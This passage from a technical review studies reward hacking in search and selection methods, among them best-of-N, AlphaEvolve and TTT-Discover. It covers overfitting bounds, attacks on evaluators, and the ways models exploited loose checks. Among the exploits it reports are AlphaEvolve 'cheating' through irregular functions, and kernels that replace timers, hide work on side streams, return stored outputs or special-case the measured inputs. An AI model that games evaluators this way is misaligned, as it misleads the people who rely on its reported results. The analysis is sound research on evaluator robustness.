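Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used small reward models as proxies and a separate, established reward model to measure the true reward. Whenever the true reward rose and then fell, they could find the peak. They also report that hedging reduced the damage on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

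A single-problem run makes the calibration much harder. HedgeTune needs true rewards, which on a hard problem someone has to establish by careful checking. The sample also has to include the very highest-ranked solutions. Gui and colleagues showed that the result at N depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of ranks, which is the top 0.004% at N = 25,600, and that no sample can guarantee continued improvement beyond its own size. The exploit from the earlier example, which appears once in 10,000 rollouts, has a 92% chance of appearing in a full run but only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a calibration sample of 1,000. If the sample misses it, HedgeTune would probably recommend more selection.

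### Why the turning point is hard to predict

It may be possible to predict the peak from the distribution of the proxy's errors. Gui and colleagues analysed a proxy equal to a bounded true reward plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, more selection never hurts. With Laplace errors, the benefit levels off. If extreme errors are much more common, the benefit eventually vanishes and the selected rollout is no better than a random one. An exploit that can produce almost any score resembles such an extreme error, because a very high score is then stronger evidence of the exploit than of a good solution.

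Even normal errors can cause harm if they are larger for bad solutions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers with mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

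If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 rollouts. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it happens at about 3,000, and if they differ by 0.2, at about 270,000. Nobody is likely to know the spread of wrong answers that precisely before a run, so the formula explains why selection can fail but doesn't give a safe N.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that selection rarely failed at the top of the ranking. All the failures occurred in code generation. The reward models were neural networks rather than programs that run and time a kernel, and the policies had fixed weights, so this failure rate is weak evidence of how often selection would fail in a run like TTT-Discover.

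Some methods accept a lower proxy reward to reduce the risk of reward exploitation. Soft best-of-N picks a solution at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models with 75 candidates. Under one kind of simulated error, soft best-of-N raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that limits the strength of selection regardless of the number of candidates, so drawing more does not reduce its performance. Both methods suit a system that answers many requests. In a search for a record-setting solution, they may discard the one people want, and checking the top solutions is usually a better use of effort.

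### How far best-of-N moves from the original policy

Researchers often plot the true reward against the KL divergence between the selected solutions and the policy's ordinary output. For best-of-N the usual formula is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives about 9.15 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at N = 25,600. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had assumed, the exact value. If a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula is accurate when every single output is so unlikely that the same one hardly ever appears twice among the N rollouts, which is plausible for long programs.

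A limit of 9.15 nats gives little protection against exploits. Raising an output's probability from *p* to 1 requires a divergence of ln(1/p), so 9.15 nats are enough to make the model always produce a kind of solution that originally appeared once in about 9,400 rollouts. Best-of-N comes close to this certainty. If such a solution outscores everything else, best-of-N has a 93% chance of selecting it from 25,600 rollouts.

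The bound also assumes independent rollouts from one fixed policy, so it applies to the best-of-N baseline for TTT-Discover but not to TTT-Discover itself, which builds on earlier solutions and changes the weights. The theorem of Khalaf and colleagues can't yet be applied to TTT-Discover either, because nobody has shown that more training steps shift probability in the orderly way the theorem requires.

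### Reusing a small set of test cases

An evaluator with a handful of test cases returns information about those same cases at every step. The score on them can then rise while the average over all the cases that users care about stays the same. Gallego derived a limit on this gap. He assumes that the N test cases are a random sample from the cases that matter, that the score on each case lies within a range of width B, and that the model learns about the sample only through *k* bits of feedback. With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score then exceeds its true average by more than

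r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

In this formula, N is the number of test cases, not rollouts, and β is the accepted probability of failure, which is unrelated to the β in the training objective.

The proof counts the candidates that the model could have proposed. If we hold the model's own random choices fixed, *k* bits of feedback allow at most 2^(k+1) candidates, including the starting solution. These candidates are all determined before the test cases are drawn, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the chance that a given candidate's measured score is too high by more than *r* is at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this bound by 2^(k+1) and setting the result equal to β gives the formula.

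Gallego works through a search of 10 rounds on three configurations, the combinations of size and other parameters on which his benchmark measures a kernel. The search learns one bit per round, namely whether the new kernel beat the old one. With k = 10, N = 3 and β = 0.05, the calculation is

r = B · √( (11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6 ) ≈ 1.33B.

The score can only vary by B in total, so this guarantees nothing. The evaluator would need about 530 configurations to bring *r* down to 0.1B. The real benchmark also returns speeds as 64-bit numbers, which raises *k* to 1,920 and the number of configurations needed to about 67,000.

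The bound holds however the feedback is used, so it also applies to runs that update the model's weights. A run with 25,600 rollouts and one bit of feedback per rollout would need about 890,000 test cases for the same precision. A held-out check needs only about 150 new cases to measure one finished solution to within 0.1B, because that solution could not have adapted to them.

### An attack that needs one bit per round

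Gallego described an attack whose gain grows at the same rate as the bound, √(k/N), so the bound's looseness reflects a real danger rather than a weak proof.

The attack requires a "richness assumption". A program must be able to sort test cases into *m* equally likely groups, and for any choice of groups, there must be a version of the program that scores σ higher on the chosen groups and σ lower on the rest. Programs can often do this easily. For example, some gamed kernels have a fast path for the benchmark's parameters.

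The attacker pairs the groups. In each round it submits a program that does better on one group of a pair and worse on the other, and learns whether it beats a reference program that treats all groups alike. The result shows which group has more test cases. If five test cases belong to the first group and three to the second, favouring the first raises the total score by 2σ. After m/2 rounds the attacker combines the better choice from each pair in one program.

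On the full range of cases, this program is exactly as good as the reference, because every group it favours is balanced by an equally likely one that it neglects. On the test set, its expected score is higher by at least (σ/8)·√(m/N) if m is at most N/4. With 48 test cases, 12 groups and σ = B/2, six bits of feedback are enough to raise the expected score by at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulation, the score rose by about 14 points. The upper bound for the same case, with β = 0.05, is about 29 points, only about twice what the attack achieved in the simulation.

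Gallego's benchmark is easier to exploit than this model. It has three fixed configurations, a kernel can recognise each of them exactly, and the feedback lists the speed on each one. Only the range of the score limits how much it can be inflated.

Ordinary searches can inflate scores substantially without such an attack. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The models' weights stayed frozen, and the system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a reused set of examples. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 held-out examples when the set had 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256.

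The worst-case bound is much higher. Even if we count only the choice between four rewrites and the old instruction in each of 20 rounds, which comes to about 46 bits, the bound allows the score to rise 26 points with 256 examples. It is more useful for deciding how many examples would be safe than for predicting what a typical search will do.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, including statistical tests, but none beat the simple rule over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

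### Test cases that a program cannot list

The attack fails if the program cannot recognise the test cases. Gallego proved this for programs that pick out cases by exact value, for instance by checking whether the input size is 4,096. Suppose a program can name at most *L* values, and no value has a probability above μ_max. The expected inflation is then at most

2σL · √(μ_max / N).

His example is a kernel for the number-theoretic transform, an operation used in cryptography. If the test cases differ in the modulus, a number that fixes the arithmetic, the kernel's author can look up the few values in the published standards and write a branch for each. If they differ in size, with about 100,000 possible values, a program with 128 branches covers almost none of them, and the bound on the gain with 2,048 test cases is 0.018σ. If the program can instead recognise 128 equally likely groups of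 test cases, the attack guarantees a gain of 0.031σ and achieved about 0.14σ in simulation.

Random sizes protect against programs with special branches for single values, but not against programs that use ranges. A kernel can split 100,000 sizes into small and large without listing any of them, and it can use finer ranges to create as many equally likely groups as the attack needs. In a simulation with 25,600 possible values, an attack based on ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as one based on single values. A kernel can also exploit a general feature of the test data, such as an even spread of values, without identifying any individual case.

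### Where the bounds do not apply

Gallego's upper bound assumes that the model learns about the test cases only from feedback. TTT-Discover's TriMul prompt lists the exact cases, so the model can tailor a kernel to them before it receives any score, and the number of bits in the feedback no longer limits how far the score can rise. However, if users will only ever need those input sizes, a gain on them is the intended gain, and performance on other sizes doesn't matter.

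The bound also compares the evaluator's scores on some cases only with its scores on others. A kernel that returns a stored result whenever the timer runs may look equally fast on every case, including new ones. Its measured score then matches its average score, so the gap that Gallego bounds is zero even though the measured speed is false. Repeated timing would not expose the kernel either, because the flaw affects every timing in the same way.

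None of the three sources of inflation exists when the evaluator computes the intended quantity exactly. In some mathematical problems, for example, the goal is to find an object that maximises or minimises a formula, and the evaluator calculates the formula's value. The calculation gives the same answer every time, so luck cannot raise a score. The reward ranks solutions in the same order as the intended goal, so stronger selection cannot favour worse ones, and there is no sample of test cases to overfit. The best of 25,600 valid objects is therefore exactly as good as its score, and the same holds for any number of objects. The evaluator's code can still contain errors, such as a rounding error or a missing validity check, and no formula based on noise, rank or the number of test cases can estimate that risk.

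## Scoring mathematical constructions

Mathematicians can often prove a bound on an unknown constant by constructing a single object. The evaluator must check that the object meets the problem's conditions and compute one number from it. If it does both correctly, the score is a proved bound. A model can exploit the evaluator only if the evaluator leaves out a condition, tests one at too few points or enforces one too loosely.

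### Bounds proved by step functions

The first autocorrelation inequality is about functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The autoconvolution of f is

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) · f(t − x) dx,

and the problem asks for the largest constant C₁ such that every such f satisfies

max (f∗f)(t) ≥ C₁ · (∫ f)².

The constant C₁ helps limit how large a set of integers can be while avoiding repeated sums. Any function f gives an upper bound on C₁. The bound is the maximum of f∗f divided by (∫ f)². For example, let f have height 2 on the left half of the interval and height 1 on the right half. Its integral is 3/4, and its autoconvolution takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1/4 and 0 at t = −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2. So C₁ is at most 1 / (9/16), or about 1.78.

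Checking those five points gives the exact maximum. A step function is a sum of blocks of equal width h. When one block slides across another, their overlap grows at a constant rate and then shrinks at a constant rate, which gives a triangle. All these triangles start, peak and end at multiples of h, so their sum is a straight line between neighbouring multiples, and a straight line reaches its maximum at one of its ends. For n steps with heights a_1, …, a_n, the evaluator that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for TTT-Discover computes

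2n · max_k ( Σ a_i · a_j over all i + j = k ) / (Σ a_i)²,

and apart from rounding, this is the bound itself.

Erdős' minimum overlap problem, from 1955, has the same structure. When the numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets A and B of equal size, the same difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, can occur more than once. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives four different differences, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives −2 twice. M(n) is the lowest possible count for the most frequent difference across all splits, and the problem is to find the limit c of M(n)/n as n grows.

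A known theorem lets mathematicians replace A with a function f on the interval from −1 to 1, whose value at each position is the share of nearby numbers that belong to A. The values of f must lie between 0 and 1, and its integral must be 1. The largest overlap between f and a shifted copy of 1 − f is an upper bound on c. For example, the constant function f = 1/2 gives c ≤ 1/2. If f is a step function, the overlap is again linear between shifts that are multiples of the step width, so checking only those shifts gives the exact maximum.

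*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve, which searches with a frozen model, to 67 problems, including both of these. The table compares the paper's results with others up to January 2026. Lower values are better.

| Method | Minimum overlap | C₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve, first results | 0.380924 | 1.50530 |
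| AlphaEvolve, later results | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 |
| Best-of-N with 25,600 rollouts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
| ThetaEvolve, from scratch | – | 1.50681 |
| ThetaEvolve, from AlphaEvolve's function | – | 1.50314 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |

TTT-Discover, which updates the model's weights, set records on both the minimum overlap problem and C₁. Its function for the minimum overlap problem has 600 steps, compared with 95 for AlphaEvolve's, and improved the bound by 16 times as much as AlphaEvolve had. Best-of-N with the same model also beat AlphaEvolve on that problem, so setting a record there didn't require training. For C₁, TTT-Discover produced a function with 30,000 steps. On a second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, it reached 0.9591, below AlphaEvolve's 0.9610.

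Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the upper bound on C₁ as 1.50287 in one place and 1.50286 in another. An upper bound has to be rounded up to remain true, so 1.50287 is the safer figure to quote.

### Conditions that an evaluator could leave out

The evaluator for C₁ requires a non-empty list of non-negative heights whose sum is at least 0.01. The sign condition is essential. Georgiev and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on a version of the problem in which f may be negative, and it reached 1.4557. An evaluator without the sign condition would accept the function it found as a record for C₁. The false gain would be more than 150 times as large as TTT-Discover's real improvement on the previous record.

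In the minimum overlap problem, failing to check the condition on the integral would be even worse, because the evaluator would accept f = 0, which overlaps with nothing and would falsely imply that c is at most 0. An evaluator might instead rescale the heights to make the integral equal to 1, but then it has to check after rescaling that no height exceeds 1.

Proved lower bounds can expose such mistakes. Mathematicians have shown that c is at least 0.379005 and C₁ is at least 1.28, so any score below these values is false. This check is tighter for the minimum overlap problem, where an exploit could improve the record by only about 0.5% before contradicting the bound, compared with about 15% for C₁.

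An expert's expectation is less reliable than a theorem. In a problem about the zeros of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to reach a certain limit, but its results fell short. When they inspected the polynomials, they found that the evaluator was correct and that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions.

### Conditions tested at sample points

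A finite list of heights describes a step function completely, but a general formula can do anything between the points that an evaluator tests. Suppose a problem requires f(x) ≥ 0 for all x from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests only x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −c · sin²(100πx), with c > 0,

is zero at all 101 points, apart from rounding error, so it passes any test with a small tolerance. Everywhere else it is negative, and its average is −c/2. If the reward rises as the average of f falls, a program can earn as much as it likes by increasing c.

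A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because the program can use a faster wave. Random test points would catch this function but could miss a narrow dip. If f is negative on only 0.1% of the interval, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random points all miss the dip, and a long run gives the model many chances to pass the check.

A reliable test needs a limit on how fast f can change. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, f can drop by at most L/200 between a grid point and the middle of the gap next to it. The evaluator can therefore guarantee f ≥ 0 everywhere by requiring f ≥ L/200 at every grid point. The wave above fails this test because its slope reaches about 314c, so its values at the grid points would have to be at least 1.57c.

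An evaluator can safely check only a sample of points if the points it misses could only have improved the score. One of the 67 problems, Schmeisser's conjecture, concerns polynomials whose zeros all lie in a disk of radius 1. A counterexample would be a polynomial and a point between its zeros that is more than 1 away from every zero of the derivative. AlphaEvolve's evaluator tried only some of the points, but any counterexample it found would have been real. Another problem asks for polynomials with coefficients +1 or −1 whose largest absolute value on the unit circle is as small as possible. Here, however, a sample can miss the largest value and make a polynomial look better than it is, so Georgiev and colleagues retested the results on a finer grid after the search.

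### Exploits in the AlphaEvolve study

Georgiev and colleagues report exploits, which they call a "cheating phenomenon", in their frozen-model searches. They attribute these to evaluators that test conditions such as positivity only at separate points, and to unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation. They don't say how often the exploits happened, but their accounts of individual problems show how some of them worked.

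The researchers first tried a problem that asks for a function f that makes the smallest value of ∫ f(x) · f(x + t) dx, for t from 0 to 1, as large as possible relative to the square of the integral of |f|. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator approximated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve "always eventually figured out a way to cheat" by proposing highly irregular functions that the integration method measured wrongly. The resulting scores were impossibly high, which is easy to recognise because a theorem limits the ratio to 0.411. The researchers would now allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width. This restriction worked well on the related autocorrelation problems, but they did not return to this one.

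Another exploit used only valid objects. The problem is to find how few triangles a large graph can have when a given share of its pairs of vertices are joined. Razborov had already proved the answer, a curve of minimum triangle density against edge density, and the experiment tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's two densities as a point, connected neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines.

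AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the true curve allows. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two of its points can run below it. For instance, at edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3, the minimum triangle densities are 0 and 2/9. At 7/12, halfway between those edge densities, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs so that the straight lines between them cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

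The repaired evaluator uses only the upper bounds that each graph proves. A graph with edge density ρ and triangle density t proves that the minimum triangle density is at most t at every lower edge density, and at most t + 3(ρ′ − ρ) at a higher edge density ρ′. The area under these bounds can't be smaller than the area under the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

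Two other evaluators have rules against degenerate solutions. One problem is to find a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Vertices that almost coincide are almost the same distance from any other vertex, so the evaluator divides the error by the square of the shortest side, which gives polygons with crowded vertices bad scores. The other problem is to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. Nearly parallel cylinders could score well because of numerical inaccuracies, so the evaluator counts only contacts inside a cube with sides of length 100.

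Repairs of this kind change what the score means, so earlier solutions need rescoring before they can be compared with later ones. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, treats the evaluator as the mathematical specification of the experiment and keeps it fixed during a run. He ran AlphaEvolve about ten times on each of three problems, with each run lasting from a few hours to two days, and closed loopholes between runs. Some of his evaluators also relabel each test case at random several times and use the worst score, so relying on arbitrary labels doesn't raise a program's score.

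### Numerical tolerance in circle packing

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so evaluators often accept small violations of a condition. The tolerance can matter more than the differences between records. One popular test problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list a sum of 2.635982 for ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary search system, and 2.635983 for ThetaEvolve, TTT-Discover and AlphaEvolve's later result.

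Suppose the evaluator accepts overlaps of up to ε = 0.000001, both between circles and across the edges of the square. Adding ε/2 to every radius in a valid packing then creates no overlap larger than ε. It raises the sum of the radii by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013, which is 13 times the gap between the two published values.

The best possible gain is slightly larger. If we subtract ε/2 from every radius in a packing that the evaluator accepts, the circles no longer overlap, and they fit in a square with sides of length 1 + ε. So if S is the best sum for a valid packing of n circles, the best sum with the tolerance is

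(1 + ε) · S + n · ε/2.

For 26 circles the gain is ε · (2.636 + 13), or about 0.0000156.

The same calculation gives a way to repair invalid packings. If the worst violation in a packing is ε, the evaluator can subtract ε/2 from every radius, divide all lengths by 1 + ε and score the result, which is valid apart from rounding. For circles of equal size, Bérczi describes an even simpler evaluator. The program submits only the centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius that fits, which is the smaller of the shortest distance from a centre to an edge and half the shortest distance between two centres. Because the program doesn't submit a radius, it can't overstate one, and the evaluator needs no overlap tolerance.

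The tolerances in TTT-Discover's own packing programs are much smaller than in the example. Its program for 32 circles allows violations of up to 10⁻¹², which can add only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the sum, too little to change the six published decimals. Its program for 26 circles allows no violations, although its numerical solver may still miss a condition slightly. But the evaluator's tolerance determines what counts as valid, and a program written to match that tolerance can use all of it. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the scoring code for a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, it wrote a program that shifted the blocks by exactly twice the evaluator's tolerance, though in that case the shift kept the stack within the limit.

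Some evaluators subtract a penalty for violations instead of rejecting the solution, which works only if the penalty outweighs any possible gain. Subtracting the overlapping area would not work for circles, because two circles of radius 0.1 that overlap by 0.000001 share an area of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, far less than the gain in radius. An evaluator for one of Erdős' problems about sets of integers takes the size of the set as a fraction of the largest possible size and subtracts 1 for every pair that breaks the rule. The fraction never exceeds 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score.

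### From exact arithmetic to formal proof

Exact arithmetic, or arithmetic with bounded error, can rule out rounding error. Standard floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits. The calculation for C₁ adds products that are never negative, so large terms cannot cancel and leave a result that is mostly rounding error. Even with 30,000 steps, adding the products directly gives a relative error of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹². This is too small to explain TTT-Discover's lead of about 0.0003 over the previous record.

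Rounding errors matter more for polynomials of high degree because large positive and negative terms cancel. In a problem where the score depends on where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call leaky, with a slower one that uses exact fractions. Another option is interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds outwards, so the true value always lies between them.

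Scoring a construction exactly can require narrowing the search. A floating-point test cannot decide with certainty whether a point lies exactly on a line, so for a problem that counts how often points lie on lines, the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction excludes some arrangements of points and lines.

An approximate solution can also lead to an exact one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The evaluator measured the total overlap between spheres, and once it was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results guaranteed that an exact arrangement exists. For another problem, about spreading points evenly on a sphere, the researchers accepted errors of up to 10⁻⁸ and left the corresponding proof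 to future work, so those solutions are very precise but still unproven candidates.

An estimated score can be higher than the score researchers can guarantee. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The researchers estimate the volume of its best object at 1.84, but they can rigorously guarantee only 1.81. Both figures exceed the best earlier candidate's estimated volume of 1.77.

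Recomputing a score independently protects against errors in the evaluator's code. For a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed areas with a geometry library and checked them by counting sample points. For step functions, recomputing the score takes a few lines of code, and a mathematician who reviewed TTT-Discover's two bounds called the check straightforward. But a second program can repeat a mistake in the specification. In the triangle-density problem, any program that connected the points with straight lines would have produced the same false score.

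A finite set of scores cannot prove a claim about every size n. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve worked on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with rectangles. The evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found an optimal solution for all perfect squares, but its results for other values were inconsistent. On another problem, about sums and products of numbers modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the expected growth rate for p around a billion. The researchers analysed the construction and concluded that this advantage becomes negligible as p grows.

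Their work on Kakeya sets shows what a proof for all sizes adds. Take points whose d coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. The evaluator averaged the normalised sizes of AlphaEvolve's sets over many large values of p. In three dimensions, one construction works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and its size is

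p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas for the sizes of sets that depend on a prime p, together with proofs. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, for example, the formula gives 53, and listing the points of the set also gives 53. Agreement made a proof more credible but did not show that it was correct.

They then used another Google system, AlphaProof, to turn the three-dimensional argument into a formal proof in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Nobody then has to trust Deep Think's reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement describes the intended problem, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

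The same checks were not possible in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof at the time. It also gave only an approximate formula for large p, so the researchers could not compare it with exact counts. They checked the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand.

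## Scoring the speed of programs

A kernel's speed depends on the input, the GPU and the surrounding software, so it has no fixed score, unlike a step function, which proves the same bound on every computer. An evaluator can test only a few combinations of input, GPU and software.

### What a kernel evaluator measures

Most kernel evaluators, like the one for TriMul, first check correctness on some inputs and then measure speed. They usually run the kernel a few times to warm up before timing it, and some benchmarks compare the kernel's time with a baseline program's time to get a speed-up.

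If the evaluator doesn't check the outputs of the timed runs, a kernel can skip the work while the timer is running, even on inputs that the evaluator tests.

The timer can also miss work. A program sends work to a GPU through a queue, called a stream, and continues without waiting for the result. If the timer waits only for the default stream, it doesn't wait for a kernel that uses another stream. As *RealisticTritonBench* explains, the timer then measures little more than the time taken to launch the work, and a later correctness check can still pass because the work has finished by then. A kernel's code can also overwrite the timing function if it runs in the same process as the timer.

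*SOL-ExecBench* gives an idea of how often coding agents do such things. Its checks flagged 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, mostly for one of four reasons.

| Exploit | Submissions | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | The kernel computes in a shorter number format and converts the result back |
| Replaced timer | 134 | The code overwrites the function that reports the elapsed time |
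| Hidden stream | 100 | The work runs on a stream that the timer does not cover |
| Stored output | 67 | The kernel saves results during the correctness check and returns them during timing |

Lower precision is the most common of these types and also the disputed one, since some benchmark designers accept it. Without it, the flagged share falls to about 8%. These figures cover all submissions, not just the fastest. A search that keeps the highest score would favour the other three types, because their apparent speed has little to do with the work they do.

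When an evaluator combines its timings with a geometric mean, a large speedup on one input size can offset slowdowns on others. In Gallego's study, one kernel for the Ising model, a simulation of magnetism, ran at 0.96 times the original speed on the two larger grids. It still won with an overall speedup of 1.13 times, so it must have run more than 50% faster on the smallest grid.

A speed-up also depends on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* lets the baseline program use TF32, a faster and less precise number format for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, so that a kernel can't appear faster merely by using a less precise format. It also tests each kernel on hidden inputs from four different distributions.

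### Gallego's searches

In his August 2026 study, Gallego asked what happens when a search optimises such a score and nobody encourages the model to cheat. Twelve of his 22 tasks come from cryptography, mainly from zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The other ten come from scientific computing and had appeared in *Metal-Sci*, an earlier benchmark by Gallego (2026). All kernels use Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Few examples of these tasks exist in Metal, so a model can't simply recall a standard solution.

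Each task has a starting kernel, three measured configurations and one held-out configuration. The held-out configuration is a new problem size for the scientific tasks. For the cryptographic tasks, it can also be a new modulus, a new elliptic curve or data with a different distribution. The score is the geometric mean of the speeds on the measured configurations, each as a fraction of the hardware's theoretical maximum. If any output is wrong, the score is zero.

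The three frozen models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each round, the model revised the best kernel so far, using the results of its last attempt on every measured configuration, and the loop kept the better version. The prompt also explained the scoring formula. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Gallego ran the final kernel on the held-out configuration only after the search ended.

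The 65 completed searches produced 53 wins, defined as kernels at least 5% faster than the starting one. On the held-out configuration, 16 of the wins (30%) failed, either by gaining less than 5% or by giving wrong output. The failure rate was similar in cryptography (9 of 32 wins) and scientific computing (7 of 21).

Gallego later ran each successive best kernel from three searches on the held-out configuration. At first, the measured and held-out scores changed in similar ways. Once the best kernel was one that treated the measured cases specially, the measured score kept rising, but on the held-out configuration the best kernels ran slower than the starting kernel or gave wrong results.

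### How the winning kernels failed

Nine of the sixteen failures gave correct results on the held-out configuration but lost their speedup. The clearest case is a kernel for sumcheck, one step of a zero-knowledge proof. It combines *d* tables of numbers and receives *d* at run time. All measured configurations had *d* = 2. In round 4, Opus added a separate branch for that value, with three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop. Every other value went to general code, which the model had no reason to tune based on the measurements. The kernel ran at 8.14 times the original's speed on the measured cases and 0.90 times its speed on the held-out case, which had *d* = 3 and a different modulus. The task description forbade building such values into the compiled program. The kernel complies with this rule because it reads *d* at run time and then checks whether it is 2.

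Searching the code for suspicious branches would reveal that one, but not the problem in Opus's kernel for carry-less multiplication, a kind of arithmetic used in encryption. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine so that each GPU thread keeps a small table of 16 precomputed values. In the measured mode, the compiler inserts three copies of the subroutine into each thread's program, and the kernel runs 2.10 times faster than the original. The held-out mode needs 15 copies. Their data doesn't fit in the thread's registers, its fastest storage, so it spills into slower memory. The kernel still produces correct output, but runs at 0.34 times the original speed.

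In two other failures the output itself was wrong. Opus wrote a sampling kernel with separate versions for problems of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and used the 32-dimension version for everything else. The kernel was 10.6 times faster on the measured cases, which had exactly those dimensions, but gave wrong results on the held-out case with 24 dimensions. The other error is much harder to see. Gemini's kernel for a table-lookup proof had a constant of about nine billion that was off by 5, in a routine for a second modulus that the measured cases never used.

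Three kernels overfitted without treating any configuration as a special case. One task adds points on an elliptic curve into numbered buckets, and in the measured cases the points are spread evenly. Gemini assigned each bucket to one lane of the GPU, which processes that bucket's points one after another. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points go into a single bucket, so one lane does much of the work while the others wait. The 6.87x speedup almost disappears as a result.

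Only the last two failures were harmless. One was the wave simulation, and the other was Gemini's kernel for a number-theoretic transform. That kernel ran 1.40 times as fast as the original on the measured sizes, but no faster on a size four times as large as the largest of them, where memory already limited the original kernel.

### When the task description gives away the held-out case

A mistake in three of the cryptographic task descriptions led to the four kernels that passed the held-out check with a special branch for it. One description listed the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", and GPT-5.5 wrote a specialised routine for each value. Its kernel achieved a 3.92x speedup on the measured modulus and 4.08x on the held-out one. This is useful for anyone who needs only those two values, but it doesn't show how the kernel would handle a third.

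To test the effect of the disclosure, Gallego reran these three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from everything the model saw. With the disclosure, the models wrote a branch for the held-out configuration in four of nine searches. Without it, none of those four cases recurred, but GPT-5.5 wrote such a branch in one other search. It tuned its code for a range of hash lengths that included the held-out one, which appears in a public standard, and the gain carried over in full.

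The disclosure therefore caused most of the special branches. Its effect on the pass rate is less clear, since seven of nine kernels passed the held-out check with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego cites the task with the two moduli as a case where the disclosure had hidden a failure.

| Model | Held-out speed with disclosure | Held-out speed without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 (with special branch) | 0.68 |
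| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |

GPT-5.5's result got much worse without the disclosure. But the other two models' results improved by about as much, and neither model had written a special branch under either condition. With only one search for each model in each condition, chance could explain all three changes.

### How much weight the 30% can bear

The other 37 wins (70%) passed the held-out check, or 33 (62%) excluding the four that used the disclosure. Many of these are substantial. Opus's kernel for adding up multiples of points on an elliptic curve ran 2.70 times faster on the measured curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one, because it reads the modulus at run time and uses the same code for any value. But passing required a gain of only 5%, so the 37 also include a bucket kernel by Opus whose speedup fell from 8.36 times to 1.18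 times.

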